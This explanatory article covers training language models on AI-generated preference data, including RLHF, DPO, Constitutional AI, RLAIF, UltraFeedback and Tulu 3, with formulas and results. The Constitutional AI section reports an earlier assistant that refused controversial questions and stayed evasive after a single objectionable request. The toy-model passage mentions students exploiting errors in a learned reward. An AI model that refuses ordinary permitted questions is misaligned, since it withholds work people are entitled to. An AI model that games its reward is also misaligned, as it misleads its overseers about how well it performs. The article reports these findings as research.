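# Training language models on AI-generated preference data

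## How preference training works and where its data come from

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model first goes through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. This gives it knowledge and fluency, but it may continue a question with more questions instead of answering it. Preference training steers the model towards what its users want. Developers take a request to the model (a prompt) and two answers to it, mark one answer as better, and adjust the model to make it more likely to produce answers like the better one. The prompt and its two answers are called a preference pair, with the better answer labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected".

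In 2022, preference labels came mostly from people. By 2024, leading open recipes took them from frontier models (the most capable models of the day), such as OpenAI's GPT-4o. This saves human labour, but it costs money and makes each new model depend on access to a stronger one. Several research groups have since tried to do without the stronger model. Some take the data from the student, which is the model in training. Others use a teacher (a model that writes or ranks the answers on which the student trains) that is smaller and weaker than the student. A weaker teacher might help even though the student is already more capable, partly because of the loss, the quantity that training reduces.

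### Imitating good answers

A language model assigns probabilities to tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. The usual notation is $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer and $\theta$ the model's adjustable weights.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate given answers. Its loss, averaged over the training examples, is

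$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

The loss is zero if the model is certain to write the given answer, and it grows as the answer becomes less likely. Lowering the loss therefore makes the model more likely to write the answers in the dataset, whatever their quality, and the loss cannot mark an answer as one to avoid. The model tends to improve if the answers are better than its own and to get worse if they are worse.

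### Learning from comparisons: RLHF

People often find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a very good one. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this. The best-known early example is InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team hired about 40 contractors to help train it. The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on about 13,000 prompts with human-written answers. The contractors also ranked between four and nine model-written answers for each of about 33,000 further prompts. Each ranking yielded between six pairs, for four answers, and 36 pairs, for nine.

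The team then fitted a reward model to these choices. A reward model is a network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, $r(x, y)$. To connect numbers with choices, RLHF commonly uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

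Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points 88%. Writing $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, the reward model's loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the loss, so Ouyang and colleagues had to set the scale's zero point by hand.

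In the last step the student writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (PPO, in this case) makes high-scoring answers more likely. The student maximizes

$$r(x, y) - \beta\,h(y), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

averaged over its own answers. The term $\beta\,h(y)$ is the KL penalty, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the student from before this step, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Without the penalty, the student could drift towards strange answers on which the reward model's scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring ones.

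Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable weights) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Their choices were noisy, though, and two contractors agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time. When an AI model makes the choices instead of contractors, the method is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF.

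### Direct preference optimization

RLHF needs a separate reward model, and the student has to write fresh answers all through the training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both. They started from a known result: the model that maximizes reward minus KL penalty has a closed form,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big)$$

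where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible answer. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for both answers in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. It cancels. Putting what remains into the reward model's loss produces the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO):

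$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big), \qquad h(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The log-ratio $h(y)$ measures how much more likely the answer $y$ has become since training began. Subtracting the rejected answer's log-ratio from the chosen answer's and multiplying by $\beta$ gives the margin, and $-\log \sigma$ turns a large margin into a small loss. The KL constraint enters through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, so the loss has no separate KL term.

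At the start, the student and the reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are 0, the margin is 0, and the loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.693$. After some training, the chosen answer might have a log-ratio of +2, making it about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected answer a log-ratio of −1, making it 37% as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is then $0.1 \times (2 - (-1)) = 0.3$, and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.3)$, or about 0.554. The table compares this case with a few others.

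| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| 0 | −3 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| −1 | +2 | −0.3 | 0.854 |

Three of the rows have the same loss, although the chosen answer has become less likely in one of them, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability. Each pair is weighted in the update by $\sigma$ of the negative margin. This weight falls as the margin grows, from 0.5 to about 0.43 in the worked example, so training concentrates on pairs that the student still orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weighting could make a model degenerate.

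The loss does not measure how good the chosen answer is in absolute terms, so two poor answers form a valid pair as long as one is better than the other. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) builds on this by arguing that the quality gap between the two answers can be enough to improve a student model that already writes better answers than either.

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, come close to the opposite view. They show that the model with the lowest DPO loss is proportional to

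$$\left(\frac{\pi_w(y \mid x)}{\pi_l(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions from which the chosen and the rejected answers come. If $\beta = 1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference model, this reduces to $\pi_w$: the student ends up writing like the chosen answers and no better. In their experiments, too, better chosen answers helped consistently, while changing the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. The tidy result depends on $\beta = 1$, however. At $\beta = 0.1$ the ratio enters to the tenth power, and the optimum can lie well beyond the chosen answers, in the direction that separates them from the rejected ones. So the formula does not settle the dispute, and the experiments have to.

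### Four ingredients of a preference dataset

A preference dataset consists of prompts, answers and rankings of those answers. If a model does the ranking, the seed data used to train it to rank are a fourth component. Each component can come from a different source.

Prompts can come from people or models. OpenAI's customers wrote most of the prompts for InstructGPT, and contractors wrote the rest. *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, mixes prompts from public datasets with real user conversations, and GPT-4o rewrote some of them. The student model can also write prompts, as it did in earlier work by Yuan and colleagues that *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites. A smaller model could write them too, since writing a usable question does not require being able to answer it.

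Models have written the answers in preference data from early on. People wrote the SFT answers for InstructGPT, but OpenAI's own models, mostly SFT versions of the student, wrote the answers that contractors ranked. *Tulu 3* uses answers from four models for each prompt, drawn from a pool of open and proprietary models. Geng and colleagues train a student with 8 billion parameters on answers from two smaller models, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 1.5 billion.

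Rankings come from the widest range of sources. In *Tulu 3*, GPT-4o rates each answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest mean rating becomes the chosen answer, and one of the lower-scoring answers, picked at random, becomes the rejected answer. The model being trained can also score its own answers in much the same way. In *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, Tao and Li (2024) use a model with only 125 million parameters to score answers.

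Some answers can be ranked without a judge. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) used short programs to check whether an answer kept to constraints such as a word limit. The chosen answer in each pair met every constraint, and the rejected answer broke at least one. With up to five constraints in a prompt, even Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in the pool, met all of them only 21% of the time. For part of its data, *Tulu 3* has GPT-4o loosen one constraint in a request, then uses the answer to the loosened request as the rejected answer to the original. Geng and colleagues count the larger model's answer as the better one, which is sometimes wrong for a single prompt but right on average.

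The seed data determine whose preferences the ranker learns. Tao and Li trained their tiny ranker on human choices for part of a dataset, then used it to label the rest, so the student learns from human judgment indirectly. A frontier model also passes on human judgment, though less visibly. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that models such as GPT-4 have often been trained with RLHF, and they give this as a reason why such models judge much as people do. In principle, the seed data could also come from a frontier model, the student or a smaller model, in which case the ranker learns that model's preferences.

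| | Prompts | Answers | Ranking | Seed data for the ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues | Customers and contractors | Mostly SFT versions of the student | Contractors | None; people judged directly |
| *Tulu 3* | Public datasets and user conversations, partly rewritten by GPT-4o | A pool of models, including the student | GPT-4o | OpenAI's own training data |
| Tao and Li | An existing dataset | The same dataset | A model with 125 million parameters | Human choices on part of that dataset |
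| Geng and colleagues | The prompts of *Tulu 3* | Two small models | A rule: the larger model wins | None |

"AI-generated preference data" can describe every row of this table, including the first, because models wrote the answers there. The word "weak" is just as ambiguous. Tao and Li, and separately Geng and colleagues, claim in their titles that weak models can train strong ones. Tao and Li keep the answers from an existing dataset and use a weak model to rank them, while Geng and colleagues replace the answers with ones from weak models and use no ranker. Because the methods differ in this way, either result could hold even if the other did not.

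### How researchers measure the result

Most of the experiments report results on a few of the same benchmarks. Three of these use an AI judge, a language model prompted to score or compare answers, so any bias in the judge affects the scores. The other two use programs to score the answers.

- AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, prefers a model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's own on 805 typical user instructions. This share is the win rate; Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, added a version that estimates what it would be if both answers were equally long.
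- MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, measures conversation over more than one turn, with 80 questions in eight categories.
- Arena-Hard measures the win rate against a fixed baseline model on 500 difficult prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from the queries of real users.
- IFEval, from Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, measures obedience to 25 kinds of checkable instruction, such as "write in more than 400 words", over 541 prompts.
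- IFBench, from Pyatkin and colleagues, measures whether that obedience extends to 58 new kinds of constraint, over 300 prompts.

IFEval and IFBench remain in use: *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026), from August 2026, reports results on both.

### The student's own answers and other models' answers

In reinforcement learning, "policy" means the model being trained, which here is the student. Researchers therefore call the student's answers on-policy, or self-generated, and other models' answers off-policy. RLHF is on-policy because the student generates new answers throughout training. DPO can use either kind.

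Researchers use the term "on-policy" loosely. In the strict sense, on-policy answers come from the student's current weights, so a stored set is slightly out of date after the first update. Many researchers also apply the term to answers that the student wrote before DPO began. *Tulu 3* counts a pair as on-policy even if only one of its two answers comes from the student. "Offline" means that the data were complete before training, which is different from off-policy. For example, *OffSeeker* (2026) trains AI research agents on preference data that are offline but self-generated. After SFT, the student makes several attempts at each task, and the two best and two worst attempts yield up to four pairs, for about 21,000 pairs in all.

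Early evidence favoured the student's own answers. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) states that conclusion in its title. *Tulu 3* likewise reports a higher average score from a mixture of on-policy and off-policy pairs than from off-policy pairs alone. Its starting set held 19,444 on-policy pairs and 96,911 off-policy pairs.

Sun and colleagues then showed that the advantage depends on the model being trained. They used DPO to train three models, each in one version on its own answers and in another on answers from UltraFeedback, a public collection written by many different models. The same ranking model labelled both sets, so only the source of the answers differed. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 24.6% to 34.0% with its own answers and to 27.7% with UltraFeedback. Zephyr-7B, which started at 8.1%,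 improved more with UltraFeedback, reaching 20.8% compared with 13.7% on its own answers. Phi-2, the smallest model, fell from 5.8% to 4.2% on its own answers and barely changed with UltraFeedback.

Zephyr's result reversed in a second round of training. After a first round on other models' answers, it reached 33.3% with a second round on its own answers, compared with 23.8% with a second round on other models' answers. Sun and colleagues infer that a student first needs more variety than its own answers can provide, and later learns more from answers close to what it would write itself. The results fit that explanation, but three models that differ in size, family and earlier training are weak evidence for a general rule, and the main comparison uses a single benchmark.

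### Distillation and self-improvement

Distillation means training a student model on a stronger model's answers or judgments. Geng and colleagues describe the usual open recipes as distillation and estimate that GPT-4o's ratings for the *Tulu 3* data cost about $10,000. In self-improvement, the student gets better without a stronger model supplying answers or rankings.

A model trained on its own answers may still be learning from a stronger model. If the student writes both answers and GPT-4o picks the winner, GPT-4o's judgment is distilled into the student. Tao and Li's setup is neither clearly self-improvement nor clearly distillation, because the student learns from a far weaker model that was itself taught by people. To interpret an experiment, one has to check separately whether the answers and the rankings came from a stronger model.

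A comparison in *Tulu 3* gives a first idea of how much the judge's strength matters. Five models judged the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and answers, and each set of labels was used to train a student. The students' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o, so using a much cheaper judge lowered the score very little. But Llama 3.1 70B, the weakest open model of the five, still had almost nine times as many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter student, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when the judge is no stronger than the model it trains.

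## AI judges in place of human raters: Constitutional AI, RLAIF and UltraFeedback

All five judges in the *Tulu 3* comparison were AI models, but in early 2022 contractors still did this job. The experiments that changed this ran from late 2022 to 2024 on models that are now long out of date, such as GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. Their scores are outdated too, but most later attempts to do without a stronger model use one of these procedures with one part changed.

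### Constitutional AI: written principles instead of harmlessness labels

Anthropic had used RLHF to train an assistant to be both helpful and harmless. Crowdworkers had rewarded refusals, so the assistant often declined controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a model that applies 16 written principles, called a constitution.

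The training has two stages. The first turns bad answers into better ones and produces no preference pairs. It starts from a model that has had RLHF for helpfulness only and so tends to go along with harmful requests. The team had 182,831 prompts designed to provoke such answers. Crowdworkers wrote 42,496 of them, and a language model wrote the rest. For each prompt, the procedure runs like this:

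1. The model answers. Asked for help with getting into a neighbour's wifi, for example, it recommends an app.
2. An instruction based on one of the principles asks the model what is harmful about its answer. The model replies that this would invade the neighbour's privacy and might be illegal.
3. Another instruction asks for a rewrite without the harmful content, and the model now advises against the idea.
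4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, each time with a randomly drawn principle, until there are four revisions.

The team then trained a fresh pretrained model to imitate the revised answers and, to keep it useful, the helpful model's answers to ordinary prompts. The first revision usually removed most of the harm. Critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, often contained inaccurate or overstated points, and large models revised almost as well without writing a critique first.

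The second stage works like RLHF, except that an AI judges harmlessness. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A separate "feedback model" then reads the conversation, the two answers (as options A and B) and one principle, such as choosing the answer that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. The label comes from the probabilities that the feedback model gives to "A" and "B" as its next token, rescaled to add up to 100%. If these are 0.54 and 0.36, the label is 60% for A and 40% for B.

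Such a soft label changes the reward model's loss. With $p$ for the labelled probability that A is better, and $\Delta$ for the reward of A minus the reward of B, the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L} = -p \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1-p) \log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

This is lowest where $\sigma(\Delta) = p$. A label of 60% therefore trains the two rewards to differ by about 0.41, while a label of 100% pushes them apart without limit. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it usually gave one option a probability near 1 and the other a probability near 0. Bai and colleagues clamped these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because students trained without the clamp gave more extreme answers.

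This stage produced 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, trained one reward model on the mixture and ran reinforcement learning as usual. The helpful model at the start of the process had also been trained with human feedback. People wrote the worked examples in the feedback model's prompt and the principles, which Bai and colleagues say they chose in an ad hoc way. The feedback model was one of Anthropic's own pretrained models and no stronger model took part, so on harmlessness the method comes close to self-improvement.

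To test the result, crowdworkers talked with two models at once and chose the better answer at each step. The team computed Elo ratings, as in chess, from 8,135 comparisons on harmlessness and 10,274 on helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, the constitutional models were less harmful than models trained on human harmlessness labels, and they were almost never evasive.

The comparison put the human labels at a slight disadvantage. The crowdworkers in the test had instructions to prefer, among equally harmless answers, the one that engaged with the request, while those who had labelled the rival's training data had just chosen the more harmless answer. Some of the lead may therefore come from better instructions rather than a better judge. This still favours the method, because a team can rewrite 16 principles in an afternoon, while changing the instructions for human raters would mean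 paying for tens of thousands of new labels. The models could over-train on the AI's preferences. Some became too harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers.

### RLAIF vs. RLHF: the same pairs with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI judges on the same pairs, which Bai and colleagues had not done. The Google team used three tasks for which human preference data already existed: summarizing Reddit posts, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. For each task, they fitted one reward model to the human labels and another to labels from PaLM 2 Large, then trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small separately against each reward model.

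The labeller read the text and two candidate answers, numbered 1 and 2, and the team used the probabilities it assigned to those two digits as a soft label. When the team swapped the candidates, PaLM 2 Large still chose the same position in 18% of cases, and PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so in 56%. To reduce this position bias, the team ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

Human raters judged the finished students. The table gives the students' win rates, along with estimated win rates for answers of equal length. "SFT" is the student before reinforcement learning.

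| Comparison | Summaries | Equal length | Helpful dialogue | Equal length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs. SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| Human labels vs. SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
| AI labels vs. human labels | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Same-size labeller vs. SFT | 68% | 59% | – | – |
| Direct scoring vs. SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | – |
| Direct scoring vs. same-size labeller | 60% | 56% | – | – |

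On these two tasks, human and AI labels worked equally well. On harmless conversation, where raters marked each answer as harmless or harmful, 88% of answers from the student trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76% for the student trained on human labels and 64% for the SFT model. Length explains much of the gain on summaries. Both trained students wrote summaries averaging more than 160 characters, compared with 132 for the SFT model.

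Reward models trained on AI labels predicted human choices less accurately than those trained on human labels. Their accuracy was 74.2% against 79.3% on held-out summaries, and 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful conversation. Even so, the students trained with the two kinds of reward model tied. In a separate test of two prompts for the labeller, the less accurate reward model produced the better student, whose summaries raters preferred 59% of the time. A labeller's agreement with people is therefore an uncertain guide to how useful it will be, which matters for any proposal to use a weak one.

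In the same-size test, the team replaced PaLM 2 Large as the judge of summaries with an instruction-tuned Extra-Small, a model no bigger than the student. Its choices matched human ones 62.7% of the time, compared with 78.0% for PaLM 2 Large and 50% for guessing. Raters still preferred the resulting student to the SFT model 68% of the time, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% for the student trained with PaLM 2 Large.

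Averaging over both orders probably helped. If the labeller picks the second position both times, the averaged label is near 50–50, which adds little information to the reward model's training but also little error. The training was not quite self-improvement, because the labeller and the student had been fine-tuned differently.

Lee and colleagues then dropped the reward model. In ordinary RLAIF the reward model learns from a fixed set of answers, and its scores become less reliable as the student's writing drifts away from them. In direct scoring, the labeller rates each new answer from 1 to 10 during training. The score is an average weighted by the labeller's probabilities,

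$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i \, P(i \mid y, x)$$

which the team rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and used as the reward. If the labeller puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the score is 7.5, or about 0.44 after rescaling. The Extra-Small labeller did better this way than through a reward model. On helpful conversation the labeller and the starting student were exactly the same model, and raters preferred the trained version 66% of the time. That is a true case of self-improvement, with people as the final judges. It is also a single task with a small student, and Lee and colleagues give no length-corrected figure for it.

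"RLAIF vs. RLHF" estimated that an AI label cost about $0.06 at GPT-4's rates at the time, compared with $0.67 for a human label. It also tested combining human and AI labels for summaries. The model trained on both beat the SFT model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the model trained on human labels alone, so adding AI labels did not improve the result. For medicine, law and employment, the paper recommended keeping trained human experts as the standard, because a student model can amplify its AI labeller's biases.

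### UltraFeedback: many models answer and GPT-4 scores

Training a general chatbot requires preference data on almost every kind of request, and in 2023 open developers had no large dataset of that sort. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built one, *UltraFeedback*, with GPT-4 as the judge. They collected 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and had four models answer each one, drawn at random from a pool of 17 that ranged from GPT-4 to much weaker models such as Alpaca-7B. The pool included several sizes of the same model family, so a given writing style appeared in both good and bad answers and a student model could not simply learn to copy a style.

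GPT-4 then scored each answer from 1 to 5 for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. To keep the scoring consistent across answers, Cui and colleagues gave GPT-4 all four together, with a written description of what each score meant, and required a reason for every score. The 255,864 answers can form about 340,000 preference pairs.

To check how often GPT-4's choices matched human ones, the team had three students compare 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed. GPT-4 agreed with each student about 60% of the time, and the students agreed with one another 55% to 58% of the time. Random choices would agree 33% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the students' majority vote 68.6% of the time.

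The exception was reasoning tasks, where GPT-4 declared fewer ties than the students did and more losses for the models Cui and colleagues trained. When the team had an expert work out the correct answers, the results closely matched the students' verdicts, not GPT-4's. People were still better than GPT-4 at judging coding, mathematics and logic in 2023 and 2024, at least on this small sample.

The UltraFeedback team used human labels too, training its main reward model on UltraFeedback plus three older datasets of human preferences. This model predicted human choices on four test sets with 71.0% accuracy, compared with 66.8% for a version trained on UltraFeedback alone. But three of the test sets came from the same sources as the added human data. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, the main model scored 65.2% and the UltraFeedback-only version 65.1%. The added human data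 evidently helped the reward model mainly to predict more labels of the same kind.

### Zephyr and *Tulu 3*: the standard recipe

UltraFeedback became widely known through Zephyr-7B, a Hugging Face chatbot. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) started from Mistral 7B, an open pretrained model, and trained it to imitate about 200,000 dialogues written by GPT-3.5. They then ran DPO on UltraFeedback, using the highest-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. Training took a few hours on 16 GPUs and needed no human labels. Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat 70B, a model ten times larger that Meta had trained with a large amount of human feedback. Zephyr remained far behind the proprietary models in mathematics and coding.

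Tunstall and colleagues also trained four versions with steps left out or exchanged, each for one pass over the data. The AlpacaEval figures are win rates against text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, so they are much higher than those on AlpacaEval 2.

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT on GPT-3.5's dialogues | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top-scoring answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
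| The same first step, then DPO on UltraFeedback | 7.00 | 86.1% |

DPO failed without prior SFT, partly because the model never properly learned the conversation format. The last two rows make a more telling comparison, since both versions were trained on the same top-scoring answers. Imitating those answers made the model worse, while contrasting them with lower-scoring ones made it better, though on AlpacaEval the gain over plain SFT was well within the margin of error. GPT-4 labelled the training data and judged both benchmarks, and Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that it is known to favour models distilled from it.

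A year later, *Tulu 3* applied this recipe on a larger scale with newer models. The final dataset for the 8-billion-parameter student has 271,409 preference pairs, and its GPT-4o ratings cost an estimated $10,000. Geng and colleagues later tried to replace this dataset.

The team ran many smaller experiments to choose the data. Adding more distinct prompts helped, but adding more pairs for the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs without new prompts barely changed the average score. The final mixture beat plain UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8-billion-parameter student and 3.3 points for the 70-billion-parameter one. The team guessed that the larger student gained more because most of UltraFeedback's answers came from models weaker than it. That explanation holds only if the absolute quality of the answers matters, which would contradict the delta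 learning hypothesis.

The team also took prompts from existing datasets, including the human-rated HelpSteer2, and used its pipeline to generate new answers and labels. Student models trained on the new versions performed better than those trained on the originals. Because both the answers and the labels changed, this does not show that GPT-4o was a better judge than the original raters.

For the final models the team used a variant of DPO that divides each answer's log-ratio by its length in tokens, $|y|$:

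$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\, h(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\, h(y_l)\right)$$

Length normalization weakens the incentive to write longer answers. In trials on UltraFeedback, the student's average score started at 55.7. Ordinary DPO lowered it to 55.2, while the length-normalized variant produced scores from 46.8 to 57.3, depending on the settings. The team tried six settings of the variant but only one of ordinary DPO, so the comparison favours the variant. The spread of about ten points between settings is also a reason for caution about the comparison of judges, where the best and worst were only 0.7 points apart.

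### Are the stronger model's judgments worth more than its answers?

In Zephyr's recipe, GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for SFT and the much stronger GPT-4 ranked the answers for DPO. DPO may have helped only because it gave the student its first real exposure to GPT-4. If so, it would have been simpler to have GPT-4 write the SFT answers and skip the preference training. Sharma, Keh and colleagues tested this explanation in *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (NeurIPS 2024).

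The experiments used about 46,000 prompts from ShareGPT, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and base models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Yi. In the AI-feedback version, the model first imitated GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts. For each remaining prompt, GPT-4 chose between an answer from GPT-3.5 and one from the model, and the researchers trained the model on these choices with DPO. In the alternative, the model imitated GPT-4's answers to all the prompts and got no preference training. GPT-4 then judged both versions on AlpacaEval, using the same judging prompt as when it labelled the pairs. This should have favoured AI feedback, since that version had been trained on the same judge's preferences.

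With one exception, AI feedback raised win rates by more than 10 percentage points over imitation of GPT-3.5. But imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model. For Mistral 7B, DPO added 14.4 points, while imitating GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 added roughly 20. Reinforcement learning with PPO added at most 3.4 points, though on a limited computing budget. When GPT-4 both wrote the SFT answers and labelled the preference pairs, preference training added little or nothing. Replacing GPT-4 with Anthropic's Claude produced the same pattern.

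Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI feedback clearly beats SFT only under two conditions:

- The pretrained model must be strong enough. Llama 7B, the exception above, gained little from GPT-4's feedback.
- The judge must be more capable than the model that wrote the SFT answers.

To find out why Llama 7B gained so little, the team swapped its preference data with Mistral 7B's. Mistral reached a win rate of 68.5% when trained on pairs with Llama's answers and 71.1% when trained on pairs with its own. Llama reached 47.6% with Mistral's pairs and 45.0% with its own. Each score had a standard error of 1.6 to 1.8 points, so the source of the answers mattered little compared with which model was being trained. Each pair also contained an answer from GPT-3.5, so the experiment did not test weak answers alone.

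They offer a toy model to explain the main result. Suppose there are 100 possible answers, ranked from worst to best. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th place and the student's around the 40th. Imitating the teacher moves the student straight to the 80th. Preference training on the student's own pairs also improves it, but those pairs contain almost no answers from the top of the range, so training has few good answers to reinforce. The penalty for moving away from the starting model also limits the improvement. A smaller penalty would let the student move further, but in practice it would then start to exploit errors in the learned reward.

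Imitating the top-scoring answers lowered Zephyr's scores, which seems to contradict the results above, but those answers often came from models weaker than GPT-4. Four models, drawn at random from the pool of 17, answered each prompt, so GPT-4 would have answered only about a quarter of the prompts. Both results are compatible with the view that the benefit of imitation depends on the quality of the answers.

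Preference training may have helped InstructGPT so much because people wrote its SFT answers. Sharma and colleagues suggest that people who have to write thousands of answers may not write very good ones, though they still prefer good ones when they compare. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that raters preferred the RLAIF student's summaries to those written by Reddit users 79% of the time. A model like GPT-4 does not have this problem. It can write an excellent answer, and doing so costs less than comparing two answers, because it has to read both to compare them.

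The objection is convincing for developers who can use a stronger model's answers. It rests on one benchmark, which did not yet correct for length, but the test favoured the opposite conclusion and the result held across several base models. The objection is weaker when no stronger model is involved. A student that judges its own answers gains nothing by imitating its judge, because it already writes that way. Preference training can still help such a student, as it did when Lee and colleagues used one model as both labeller and student. In that case the second condition may not hold, and the toy model would predict only modest gains.

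### Combining human and AI labels since 2025

By 2025 developers were using AI feedback for much more than labelling pairs. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as a way to replace human labels entirely or add to them. It notes that developers also use the same AI judges for evaluation and for scoring answers against rubrics, written lists of what a good answer should contain. Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without a checkable answer. When an answer can be checked, developers can do without a judge. In the last stage of training, *Tulu 3* gave the model a fixed reward for a correct solution to a mathematics problem and nothing for a wrong one. Preference pairs built for mathematics and coding had slightly lowered the average score.

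A statistical overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), treats an AI label as a stand-in for a human one. In the notation used earlier, the judge replaces $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ with $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. A larger dataset averages out random errors in the judge's labels, but it reinforces the student's wrong preference if the judge has a consistent bias, for example towards longer answers. A small set of human labels can then be useful because it reveals the bias. The overview cites work from 2026 that combines plentiful, biased AI labels with a limited amount of good human data and proves that the mixture recovers human preferences under certain conditions. Human labels had a less specific role in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which simply pooled them with AI labels.

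It is harder to tell where human labels still have the advantage, because the direct comparisons above all used judges from 2024 or earlier. GPT-4's weakness on reasoning tasks, in particular, is poor evidence about judges in 2026, when AI systems prove new theorems. The gap in predicting human choices may last longer, since a judge cannot work out what people prefer by reasoning alone.

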